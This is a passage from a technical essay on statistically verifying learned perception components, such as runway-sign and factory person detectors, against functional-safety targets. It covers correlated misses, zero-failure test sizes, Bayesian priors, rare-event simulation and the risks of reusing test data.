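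Slight dependence between misses is enough to exceed the error budget. Suppose a few signs are so faded that the model misses them in every image, and the misses on all other signs are independent with a rate of 0.1. The independent misses use 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the budget, which leaves 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the faded signs, so at most three signs in 20,000 may be faded. Such signs would account for only 0.15 per cent of all missed images, so a tester who looks at the overall miss rate would not notice them.

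Pai accepts that the images form a correlated series, which violates the binomial model's assumption of independence. He replies that the calculation should be used only to set requirements, and that verifying the learned component requires realistic, dependent image sequences. He also argues that random behaviour lies between perfect and consistently wrong behaviour, so requirements derived from it are the minimum.

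The reply works only because his list of requirements includes the budget itself. Testing whole image sequences against the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would catch the model that misses every tenth sign completely, but a verifier who checks only the miss rate per image would accept it. The 0.1 figure is a useful target for developers, who can measure it early and with little effort, but meeting it is weak evidence that the system meets its budget.

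### Nine frames in a factory

A person detector from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, involves the same assumption and also has a problem with units. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes a system much like the robot in the earlier examples. Its designers translate a "sufficiently low" miss rate into PL b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

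The test set used by Kurzidem and colleagues has 2,520 frames with 7,532 annotated people. The model missed 1,897 of them, a miss rate of 0.252. The set deliberately includes difficult cases, such as people who are almost completely covered. To reach the limit, they propose combining the results of consecutive frames and counting a failure only if the model misses the person in all of them. This is the binomial formula with a threshold of one, which reduces to $p^n$. The failure probability is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ with eight frames and 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ with nine, so they conclude that nine frames are enough.

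But 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability for one window of nine frames, while the limit for PL b is a frequency per hour, so the comparison leaves out the demand rate. At one demand an hour, the detector fails dangerously about 4 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is within the limit. At 60, it fails dangerously 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is 24 times the limit for PL b and also above the limit for PL a. Nine frames are enough for up to about 2.4 demands an hour, if the whole limit is allocated to the model and the hardware never fails.

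Adding frames probably improves safety less than the same arithmetic implies. At 60 demands an hour, 12 frames would satisfy PL b and a 13th would satisfy PL d, whose limit is ten times stricter, but one more picture of the same scene is unlikely to make a robot ten times safer.

Kurzidem and colleagues say the calculation is valid only if the frames are statistically independent, which they equate with the absence of systematic errors, but they go on to show several such errors. In one image a worker bends down to tie a shoe, and in another a worker carries a box that hides most of the body from the camera. They also name protective suits as a cause of misses. If the camera takes ten frames a second, nine frames last 0.9 seconds. Tying a shoe takes longer than that, and a protective suit may stay on for a whole shift, so the results for these workers in the next eight frames will largely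 match the first. In the extreme case, the probability of missing someone in all nine frames is the same as for one frame, 0.25.

They respond by adding further cameras and a conventional motion detector, which may find a person the model does not recognise. A longer window would do little to help the model detect a crouching worker.

### How long misses last

The calculation needs the probability that the model will miss an object again after missing it once, which cannot be derived from the miss rate alone. Several findings from research on automated driving suggest that this probability is far higher than the average miss rate.

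*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated". One example comes from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. A detector detects a distant car, misses it for three time steps and then detects it again. Motro and Ghosh attribute the gap to the car's distance and its black surface, which absorbs the sensor's laser light. Neither changes much from one moment to the next.

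Some misses last for only one image. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) investigates cases where a detector scores an object highly in the images before and after, but not in the one between. A confirmation threshold handles such misses well. However, the paper's definition selects isolated misses, so these cases do not show how common longer gaps are.

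Gaps of several frames appear in other comparisons. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects, measures the longest run of consecutive misses as a share of the time the object is present. The existing methods it tests often detect objects in bursts, separated by periods with few detections. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compares a simulation that drops vehicles at random with one that imitates a real laser sensor. Both leave a similar number of vehicles visible on average, but in the realistic version a truck may block the sensor's view of everything beyond it for as long as the sensor's own car follows it. Such gaps cause a traffic-light controller to underestimate delays, while random gaps do much less harm.

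The length of the gaps between detections also affects whether vehicles crash. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varies both the share of frames in which an automated vehicle detects the vehicle ahead and the longest interval without a detection. The interval has much more influence on collisions. The vehicle can avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps are short enough. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore describes a hazard by the number of consecutive misses. In its example of a stopped car ahead, the tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

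Engineers can account for persistence with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Motro and Ghosh give every object two states, detectable and undetectable. An undetectable object produces no detections until it changes state. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar chain with the states "present" and "dropped", because information about a neighbouring vehicle typically stays missing for more than one frame.

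The chain changes how software should interpret a gap in detections. Suppose a tracker assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to a car's existence, and the detector then misses the car three times in a row. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.05, the probability falls to 11 per cent. If instead cars are detectable 95 per cent of the time and the influence of the present state halves with each time step, the probability falls only to 87.5 per cent, because three misses in a row are over 50 times more likely under this model.

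For the runway signs, the same degree of persistence has a large effect. If the average miss rate is 0.1 and the influence of a miss halves from one image to the next, the model misses an image with a probability of 0.55 after a miss and 0.05 after a detection. Summing the probabilities of all sequences of 12 images with at least seven misses gives a failure probability of 0.015 per sign. This is 76 times the budget, even though the influence of a miss halves within about a tenth of a second.

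| Assumption about misses (miss rate 0.1 per image) | Probability of overlooking a sign | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| Markov chain, influence halves with each image | 0.015 | 76 |
| All 12 images fail together | 0.10 | 500 |
| Worst possible arrangement | 0.17 | 857 |

In Motro and Ghosh's tests, the two states made little difference. A common score for tracking accuracy rose from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weak detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. However, this score averages over all objects and frames, while a safety budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ depends on the few objects that stay invisible. A chain with one fixed persistence may also be too optimistic about these objects, because it treats a faded sign and a momentary flicker alike.

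The safety case by Salay and colleagues contains a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence of errors in terms of the errors in single frames. Engineers may choose a different expression for each condition that affects perception, such as rain, because the condition can change how the errors depend on one another. The binomial formula is one possible linking expression. The bound $np/(n-k+1)$ is another, and it requires no assumption about dependence.

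Testers can avoid the choice by treating a whole approach or a whole recording as one case, but this leaves them with far less evidence. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a limit on false detections that holds in one condition, such as clear weather, also holds in another, such as rain. When they counted every frame as an independent case, they could settle the question in 168 of 240 comparisons. When they counted each continuous recording as one case, they could settle it in only five. One of their two datasets has 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings. Frames within a recording are not independent, so only the count by recording gives a valid error probability.

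### Misses and false alarms

The miss rate depends partly on the choice of decision threshold. A detector gives each possible object a score, and the decision threshold is the lowest score that counts as a detection. It applies to a single image, whereas the confirmation threshold applies to the number of detections in a window. Lowering the decision threshold turns some misses into detections, but it also makes the detector mistake more coat racks and shadows for people.

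Suppose the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for images without a person and 6 for images with one. If the robot reacts to single images, each step up in safety level requires a miss rate ten times lower. The table shows how this affects false detections for a camera that takes ten images a second.

| Miss rate per image | Decision threshold | False detections per empty image | Average time between false detections |
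|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.9 | 0.0018 | one minute |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 | 0.011 | nine seconds |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 | 0.041 | two and a half seconds |

Each step multiplies the number of needless stops by about four to six. The numbers are high even though the two groups of scores hardly overlap, because the model can miss a person only during an approach but can raise a false alarm in any of the 36,000 images it processes per hour. Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, which would worsen the trade-off between misses and needless stops.

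Patel and Jung measured the opposite exchange with a laser-based car detector. They combined four networks and rejected any detection for which the networks' outputs indicated too much uncertainty. To keep the average share of false detections per frame below 1 per cent, they had to reject most of the correct detections too. Rejection thresholds taken from one condition that met this limit in another kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen for the condition itself did little better, with a median of at most 33 per cent. They found no threshold that met a limit of 0.1 per cent. The vehicle plans its route without the rejected cars, just as if the detector had never found them.

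A confirmation threshold reduces needless stops if false detections are isolated, but some persist. Motro and Ghosh show a place beside a road where the detector classifies a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together as a car. Each detection has a confidence of only 0.15, but a tracker that treats the detections as independent soon assigns a probability of 99.8 per cent to a car being there. Likewise, a coat rack that resembles a person will stop the robot until someone moves it, however many images the system requires for confirmation.

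Designers who need a stricter level can also lengthen the window and keep both thresholds in proportion, but the system then needs more time and space. Kurzidem and colleagues assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so at ten images a second, each extra image lets a person come 16 centimetres closer before the system decides. The cameras therefore have to watch a larger area, and the robot has to stop for people who are further away. Designers cannot lengthen the window for the aircraft at full taxiing speed, because detection already uses all 19 metres available.

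The remaining option is a better model whose scores separate people more clearly from everything else. Only this option lowers both misses and false alarms without slowing the reaction. A stricter safety level therefore means more development and data, more needless stops, or more floor space.

### When a false alarm is dangerous

The robot's designers can accept many needless stops to avoid a single miss. On a motorway, however, the reaction to a false alarm may itself cause an accident. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, distinguish errors that make a situation seem more dangerous than it is from errors that make it seem less dangerous. The first may cause an unnecessary emergency stop, the second a failure to brake. They calculate the rate of collisions as

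$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{over}} \times p_{\text{over}} + \lambda_{\text{under}} \times p_{\text{under}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{under}}$ are the rates at which the perception system overestimates and underestimates the danger, and $p_{\text{over}}$ and $p_{\text{under}}$ are the probabilities of being in a traffic situation where such an error leads to a collision. A needless stop leads to a collision when another vehicle is following too closely to react.

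In recordings of German motorway traffic, Oboril and colleagues found that a false alarm has noticeable consequences only if it lasts more than a second and causes continuous hard braking. At 130 kilometres per hour, a one-second false alarm leads to a collision with serious injuries only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. They therefore concentrate on misses in this setting. False alarms could matter more in traffic with shorter gaps between vehicles.

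False alarms need their own error budget where they are dangerous. Suppose needless braking may cause at most 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, and another vehicle follows within the critical distance for 2 per cent of the driving time. The car may then brake hard for a non-existent obstacle at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once in 200,000 hours. This calculation assumes that false alarms are no more frequent when another vehicle is close behind, which may not hold in dense traffic. With limits on both types of error, designers can no longer meet a stricter miss rate simply by lowering the decision threshold.

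The aircraft's fault tree places missed signs and false detections under the same top event, because a needless warning also counts as a malfunction. Pai nevertheless gives the entire budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to missed signs and assumes that the scene contains nothing the model could mistake for a No Entry sign. He leaves false detections to later work and concedes that his requirements are too optimistic until he includes them.

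## From a miss rate to a test size and a pass criterion

The runway-sign system may miss at most one sign in 5,000, and the robot may miss at most one approach in eight million. Testers cannot observe either system's actual miss probability directly. They can only stage or record a limited number of cases and count the failures, so they need a rule for how many cases to run and how many failures to accept.

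### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails each test with probability $p$, regardless of how the other tests went. It then passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A system that is too unreliable may pass by luck, and the testers want to keep the probability of this below a chosen value $\alpha$. They only need to consider a system that sits exactly at the limit, because a worse one is even less likely to pass. The condition is

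$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.05 means 95 per cent confidence. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the rule becomes about $3/p$ tests at 95 per cent confidence and $4.6/p$ at 99 per cent. For a limit of 0.01 per demand, the exact formula gives 299 and 459 tests.

The formula also converts a test size into an upper bound on the failure probability. The robot stopped on all 1,000 approaches, so its failure probability is below 0.003 with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is 24,000 times the robot's budget of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. The testers would need 24 million approaches without a failure to support the budget at the same confidence.

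The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test procedure. If testers apply the procedure to many systems at the limit or worse, at most 5 per cent will pass. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe the level as a more than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. That chance depends on what the assessor believed before the test. The figure is about right for someone who thought every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, but someone with good reasons to distrust the model should be less confident after the same 299 tests.

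The rule holds only if the failure probability stays constant, the outcomes are independent, and the testers notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that one failure can mask another. The robot's arm might stop because the model mistook a pallet for a person while missing the real person beside it. A tester who watches only the arm would record a success, so testers also have to compare the model's output with the person's actual position.

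Memory in the system can make test outcomes depend on one another. A network that processes single images has no memory, but the confirmation window stores earlier detections. Ladkin and Littlewood accept software with memory if it returns to a defined initial state before each demand. For the robot, this means treating a whole approach as one test and clearing the window before the next.

### Permitting a few failures

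Under the zero-failure rule, a single miss fails the model, even if the model is much better than required. Testers can permit a few failures if they run more tests. If they permit $k$ failures in $n$ tests, a system at the limit must have a probability of at most $\alpha$ of producing $k$ or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \le \alpha$$

If $k$ is the observed number of failures, the value of $p$ that makes the two sides equal is the exact upper limit on the failure probability, called the Clopper–Pearson limit. The table gives the test sizes for a limit of 0.01. The last two columns show how often a good model passes the 95 per cent test.

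| Failures permitted | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% | Pass rate if the true value is 0.005 | Pass rate if the true value is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 459 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 662 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 838 | 39% | 97% |

A model with half the permitted miss rate will probably fail any of these tests. Developers who want a reasonable chance of passing therefore need either a miss rate well below the limit or a longer test that permits more failures.

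The testers also have to choose a row of the table before they start. Suppose they run 299 tests, see one failure, extend the test to 473, see another and extend it to 628. Each row on its own has a false-pass probability of 5 per cent, but a model exactly at the limit passes under this procedure about 9 per cent of the time, because it has three chances to pass. Ladkin and Littlewood refer to published stopping rules for tests of this kind.

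Statistical software can introduce an error in the other direction, because many programs report a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which divides the 5 per cent between an upper and a lower limit. After 299 tests without a failure, the upper limit of this interval is 0.0123, so the model seems to have missed a target that it has met. Only the upper limit matters for safety, so a one-sided interval is enough, and it reduces the number of failure-free tests needed from 368 to 299.

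### Test effort for each SIL

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) sets out how much failure-free experience operators would need to demonstrate each SIL statistically. The table follows the same approach but gives exact rather than rounded numbers of demands and converts the hours into years on one unit.

| Level | PFD limit | Demands without failure, 95% / 99% | PFH limit | Hours without failure, 95% / 99% | Years on one unit, 95% |
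|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 29 / 44 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ / 4.6 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 299 / 459 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ / 4.6 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 / 4,603 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ / 4.6 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 / 46,050 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ / 4.6 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

These values use the upper, more lenient end of each SIL band. This is enough to show that a function reaches the level, since a function whose failure probability falls below the band is better than the level requires. A table based on the lower end would require ten times as much testing, so comparing published tables requires knowing which end each one uses.

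The table assumes that the learned component may use the whole limit. The robot's detector is allotted only half of the SIL 2 limit, so it needs 6 × 10⁶ hours of testing, about 680 years on one robot. The demand rate does not affect this figure, because more approaches per hour lower the permitted failure probability per approach but also supply proportionally more test cases.

Testers can save time by staging demands instead of waiting for them. If someone walks up to the robot every ten seconds, day and night, the 24 million approaches take 7.6 years. A thousand robots could also run the model in ordinary service while an existing safety scanner still stops the arm. They would collect the 6 × 10⁶ hours in about eight months, but all of them would need the same version of the model.

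Low demand rates make the task much easier. A technician enters the closed cell once every hundred hours, so the detector there is allowed to fail in 5 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches. Testing this requires about 60,000 staged approaches, or a week of testing at one every ten seconds. The approaches would have to vary as much as real ones do, which is harder to arrange than the number.

### Operating experience and Annex D

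The test cases may also come from past use. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 describes a probabilistic approach for "pre-developed software". IEC (2010) labels the annex informative, so it is guidance rather than a requirement. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the amount of operating experience it calls for is based on the same theory as the zero-failure rule. Kaindl and Kramer suggest, as an example of its use, that software originally built for SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful operation.

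IEC 61508 sets no failure rate that software has to meet, even with Annex D, but Ladkin and Littlewood argue that software inherits a reliability requirement from the function it performs. They would like statistical demonstrations to be routine, but know of very few that developers have carried out adequately.

They also think the annex itself contains less than a basic statistics course. Assessors have told Ladkin of developers who want to enter their operating hours into the formula and read off a SIL. In his example, a client has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system and claims that the system is good enough for a SIL 3 function, for which the table requires only 3 × 10⁷ hours.

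Ladkin objects that a single test here is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, including every input the system received. Such a sequence of inputs almost certainly never repeats. He concludes that the record supports the claim only if exactly the same small set of sequences occurs again, which nobody could show.

Taken literally, this objection would also rule out nearly every statistical test of a vision system, because no two camera images are identical. The zero-failure rule requires past and future inputs to come from the same distribution, but the inputs need not repeat, so a sample of images that are all different can still support a valid bound. Ladkin is right, however, that a log of operating hours does not show that the distribution stays the same, and the client in his example offers no other evidence.

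*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that the method has been used successfully to assess the protection software of British nuclear power plants. Such software suits the theory well because it often starts from the same state at each demand and responds over a short period. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) still describes statistical evaluation of safety-related software in general as controversial.

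### Hoeffding's inequality

Pai sizes the test of his sign detector differently. The detector's measured miss rate must not exceed 0.1 per image, while the error budget tolerates a true rate of 0.124. The test must therefore be large enough that the measured rate is unlikely to fall far below the true one. For $n$ independent samples, a true error rate $R$ and a measured error rate $\hat R$, Hoeffding's inequality states that

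$$\Pr(|R-\hat R|>\varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, the largest acceptable gap between the two rates. If $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger gap, the test needs

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Pai sets the tolerance to 0.012, half of the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, and $\delta$ to 10⁻³. The result is 26,393 samples.

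The number is high because the inequality holds for any distribution with a bounded range. It has to cover the worst case, in which errors vary as much as the results of a fair coin toss, with a variance of 0.25. Misses at a rate of 0.124 have a variance of only 0.109. Pai calls his figure a pessimistic worst case and suggests that the normal approximation to the binomial distribution would give a smaller one. With the same tolerance and $\delta$, that approximation gives about 8,200.

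Pai's safety margin also increases the number of images needed. The testers could require only that a detector with a true miss rate of 0.124 have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing a miss rate of 0.1 or less in the test. They would then need about 1,800 images, based on binomial limits. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number, and Hoeffding's inequality accounts for most of the remaining difference.

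Hoeffding's inequality is of little use for rare failures. To show a failure probability below 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence when no failures occur, its one-sided form requires 14,979 tests, while the zero-failure rule requires 299. A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests under the zero-failure rule and a hundred times as many under Hoeffding's inequality. For the robot's budget, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 10¹⁴ approaches.

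The inequality also assumes independent samples, so it does not solve the problem of correlated images. The 12 images from one taxi operation cannot count as 12 samples, so in the worst case the testers need 26,393 different encounters with a sign.

With that many encounters, they could test the error budget directly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system overlooks fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, they need 14,978 encounters without an overlooked sign, or 34,536 for 99.9 per cent confidence. The effort is similar, and the result covers the whole detection process, including any tendency to miss the same sign repeatedly.

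### Failure rates too low to test

Two 1993 papers argued that testing alone cannot establish the lowest failure rates that safety engineers ask for. They are Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

Their argument begins with the zero-failure rule, under which showing that software meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, at 95 per cent confidence, takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to accumulate those hours. If the software fails during that time and engineers correct it, the corrected software is a new program and the count has to start again.

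Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid the long test. Developers can extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they correct a program, but the extrapolation goes far beyond anything they have observed. They can also combine several independently written versions, so that the system fails only when all of them fail together. The low failure rate then depends on the versions failing independently, and testing that assumption takes as long as testing the combined system.

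Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something about which the assessor has beliefs and updates them with each observation. Suppose the assessor starts with no preference for any rate and sees no failure in $t$ hours. The probability of no failure in a further $s$ hours is then

$$\Pr(\text{no failure for } s \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

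After a year without a failure, the chance that the next year will also be free of failures is only 50 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the test has to run without failure for 19 times as long as the future period. The assessor could reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with strong evidence from other sources.

The arithmetic and the formula don't depend on how developers produced the software, so both apply equally to learned components. In an earlier edition of its standard, IEC (2000) recommended the paper by Littlewood and Strigini and warned that "ultra-high levels of reliability" are very difficult to demonstrate with these techniques. Ladkin and Littlewood still see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone at SIL 2 and above.

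Statistical testing can still be useful despite this argument. Littlewood and Strigini thought so too, and later wrote *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997) for the European Space Agency. Manufacturers can readily run the test of 299 demands for a rarely used SIL 2 function and the 60,000 approaches for the closed cell, but most could not run the test for the robot that people approach four times an hour.

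### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and the zero-failure rule does not use that knowledge. Bayesian methods can, but they require a complete prior distribution, which states how probable each possible failure rate is. Few assessors could justify such a distribution, and one chosen for convenience may make the system look safer than it is.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed, asks for much less. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is no higher than some low value $\varepsilon$. The method then considers every prior distribution that agrees with this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. To show a failure probability of at most $p$, where $p$ is higher than $\varepsilon$, the worst prior puts the probability $\theta$ exactly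 at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the limit is 0.01 and earlier evidence makes the assessor 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.001. After 83 tests without a failure, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 and the second term in the denominator is 0.1 × 0.434 = 0.043. The confidence therefore reaches 0.95 after 83 tests instead of 299. The table shows how the required number of tests depends on the earlier evidence.

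| Prior confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001 | Tests for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 419 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior evidence reduces the number of tests only if the prior confidence is above about 56 per cent. Below that, the method requires more tests than the zero-failure rule, because it assumes that any system exceeding the limit exceeds it only slightly, which makes it hardest to detect.

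For conventional software, the prior confidence may come from proofs, reviews and the record of similar programs. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work by Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) that combines test results with evidence that a program contains no faults, meaning $\varepsilon$ is zero. Developers of learned components cannot use this approach because they know their models make errors. They have to justify a low but positive failure probability, and what they know about the training process gives little indication of its size.

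If the robot's assessor were already 90 per cent confident that the model misses at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ of approaches, a tenth of the budget, the required number of test approaches would fall from 24 million to 6.6 million. That is still a very long test. To finish with only 1,000 approaches, the assessor would have to be 94.9995 per cent confident of that bound beforehand. The tests would add only the last 0.0005 percentage points, so the safety claim would rest almost entirely on the earlier evidence.

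A single miss also reduces the method's guaranteed confidence to zero, because the worst prior then puts the favourable probability at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the miss rules out. Assessors who expect some failures, as they should with a learned component, have to add another assumption, such as a lowest believable failure rate. Zhao and colleagues applied the approach to road tests of automated vehicles, where collecting enough miles is much the same problem.

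Another way to use additional knowledge is to change the claim. Ladkin and Littlewood cite a paper in which Bishop (2013) bounds the total number of failures and accidents to expect, instead of the failure rate. His bound accounts for other safeguards that prevent some accidents and for engineers correcting software after it fails. The safeguards may work equally well for a learned component. It is less certain that engineers can correct such a component, because retraining on a missed image may not remove the cause of the miss and may cause misses elsewhere.

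### Rare-event simulation

A simulator can generate approaches much faster than people can walk up to a robot. Simulation is already used to verify learned flight controllers: Ladkin's 2024 paper quotes Nguyen and Jacklin, who wrote in 2010 that the current approach was Monte Carlo simulation, which draws test conditions at random. But random drawing is inefficient when failures are rare, since a model that exactly meets the robot's budget would miss about once in eight million simulated approaches.

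Rare-event simulation makes dangerous situations more frequent and corrects for this afterwards. In importance sampling, a common form, the simulator draws scenes from an altered distribution $Q$ instead of the operational profile $P$. Each miss then counts in proportion to how much more often the simulator produced that scene than it would really occur:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} m(x_j)\,\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}$$

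As before, $m(x)$ is 1 if the model misses the person and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model misses only people who crouch against a bright window. Such a person appears in one approach out of 100,000, and the model misses 1.25 per cent of them. If the simulator shows such a person in half of its runs, 16,000 runs produce about 100 misses. Each miss has a weight of 10⁻⁵ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 16,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. Simulation without reweighting would need 800 million runs to produce as many misses.

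The saving depends on knowing where the model fails. If the model also misses people in reflective suits, and the designers of the simulation did not make such suits more frequent, the 16,000 runs may include no one wearing one. The estimate then omits these misses, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

An error in the profile carries over directly to the estimated failure probability. If people actually crouch by the window in one approach out of 10,000, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate. The simulated images also have to cause the same errors as real ones. A model may detect a cleanly rendered worker and miss a real one seen through a dusty lens, or the reverse. The engineers can compare simulated and real results for common scenes, but they have few real examples of the rare scenes on which the estimate depends.

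For the robot, 16,000 simulated runs are therefore weaker evidence than 24 million real approaches, even though both appear to support the same number. The simulated runs still help find weaknesses, because a miss gives the developers something specific to check with a real camera.

### Choosing the confidence level

Ladkin and Littlewood use 95 and 99 per cent as typical confidence levels, but they do not endorse either in general and say that others may suit a particular case. IEC 61508 sets no numerical target for software alone, so it prescribes no confidence level for it either. A manufacturer has a financial interest in a low level, so it makes sense for the assessor or regulator to set or approve the level before the test, when nobody knows which level the model would pass.

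It is less clear whether the confidence level should rise with the SIL. Each step up in SIL already sets a stricter limit, which makes the test ten times longer. If an assessor initially considers all failure probabilities equally likely, then after a successful test at 95 per cent confidence they will expect a failure probability of about a third of the limit. On this view, 95 per cent leaves some margin at every SIL.

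The argument for a higher confidence level is that an average hides the occasional bad system that passes by luck. At SIL 1 such a system may cause a few minor injuries before the manufacturer withdraws it, while at SIL 3 or SIL 4 one accident may kill many people. The extra testing is also fairly modest. Compared with a zero-failure test at 95 per cent confidence, a test at 99 per cent is 54 per cent longer, and one at 99.9 per cent is 2.3 times as long. If the manufacturer can carry out the test for a high SIL at all, the additional confidence seems worth the longer test.

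Pai explicitly chooses $\delta$ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. There is no statistical reason for the two to be similar, because the safety objective limits how often the aircraft's warning fails, while $\delta$ limits how often the test gives a misleading result. For the robot, a $\delta$ of 10⁻⁷ would make the zero-failure test more than five times as long as it is at 95 per cent confidence.

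### Retraining and reused test data

A test result applies only to the model tested. Kaindl and Kramer note that Annex D covers only software that is reused without any change. Retraining may change every parameter of a network, so a robot maker who updates the model once a year would have to repeat the whole test each time or argue that the old results still provide prior evidence for the new model.

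Testing a retrained model on the old test cases saves effort, but the result can mislead if some of those cases were used in the retraining. Suppose a model misses three people in 299 test approaches. The developers add the three recordings to the training data, retrain the model and repeat the test. The new model passes without a miss, perhaps because it has learned to recognise these recordings. Its miss rate on new approaches may hardly have changed.

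The zero-failure rule fails here because it assumes that the cases are new to the model. The formula $(1-p)^n$ gives the probability that a fixed model passes all $n$ randomly drawn cases. Once the developers have used the cases to change the model, its success on them is partly a result of those changes, so the formula no longer limits the probability of a false pass.

Reusing test cases causes problems even if no test image enters the training data. Suppose the developers train 20 models, each with a true miss rate of exactly 0.01, run all of them on the same 299 cases and keep one that passes. Each model has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Testing each model on new cases would make each individual result valid, but a developer who submits enough models would still get one through by luck.

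Testers can allow several attempts if they fix the number in advance and divide $\alpha$ by it. With ten attempts and an overall $\alpha$ of 0.05, each attempt has to meet 0.005, which takes 528 cases without a failure instead of 299. The testers can use the same 528 cases each time, as long as they keep them secret, tell the developers only that a model has failed, and stop at the first pass. The developers then don't learn which people the model missed, so they cannot adapt the next model to the test. They need a separate set of images to find out what to improve.

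## Whether the test data represent real operation

Keeping the test cases secret stops developers from fitting a model to them, but it does not make the cases resemble situations on the factory floor. The zero-failure rule bounds the failure probability for the mix of situations the testers sampled. The bound applies to real operation only if the mix there is the same.

Suppose the test set contains no approaches through steam from a nearby machine. If $q$ is the share of real approaches that happen in such omitted conditions, then

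$$p_{\text{operation}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{tested}} + q\,p_{\text{omitted}}$$

If steam is present in 1 per cent of approaches and the miss rate in steam is 10 per cent, the second term is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. More tests lower the bound on $p_{\text{tested}}$ but leave this term unchanged, and it is 8,000 times the robot's budget of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. To stay within the budget, conditions with a 10 per cent miss rate could occur in at most one approach in 800,000. At four approaches an hour, that is one in about 23 years, so the people who plan the tests may never have seen such conditions.

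A random sample of real approaches deals with this problem automatically. It would probably include some steam, and the zero-failure bound already allows for conditions too rare to appear in the sample.

### Image sets as quota samples

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that hardly any image test set is a random sample. Its creators choose a list of classes, often decide how many images each class should have, and fill the classes with images from search engines or photographs they take. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling, as when an interviewer who needs fifty pensioners questions the first fifty who are willing to stop.

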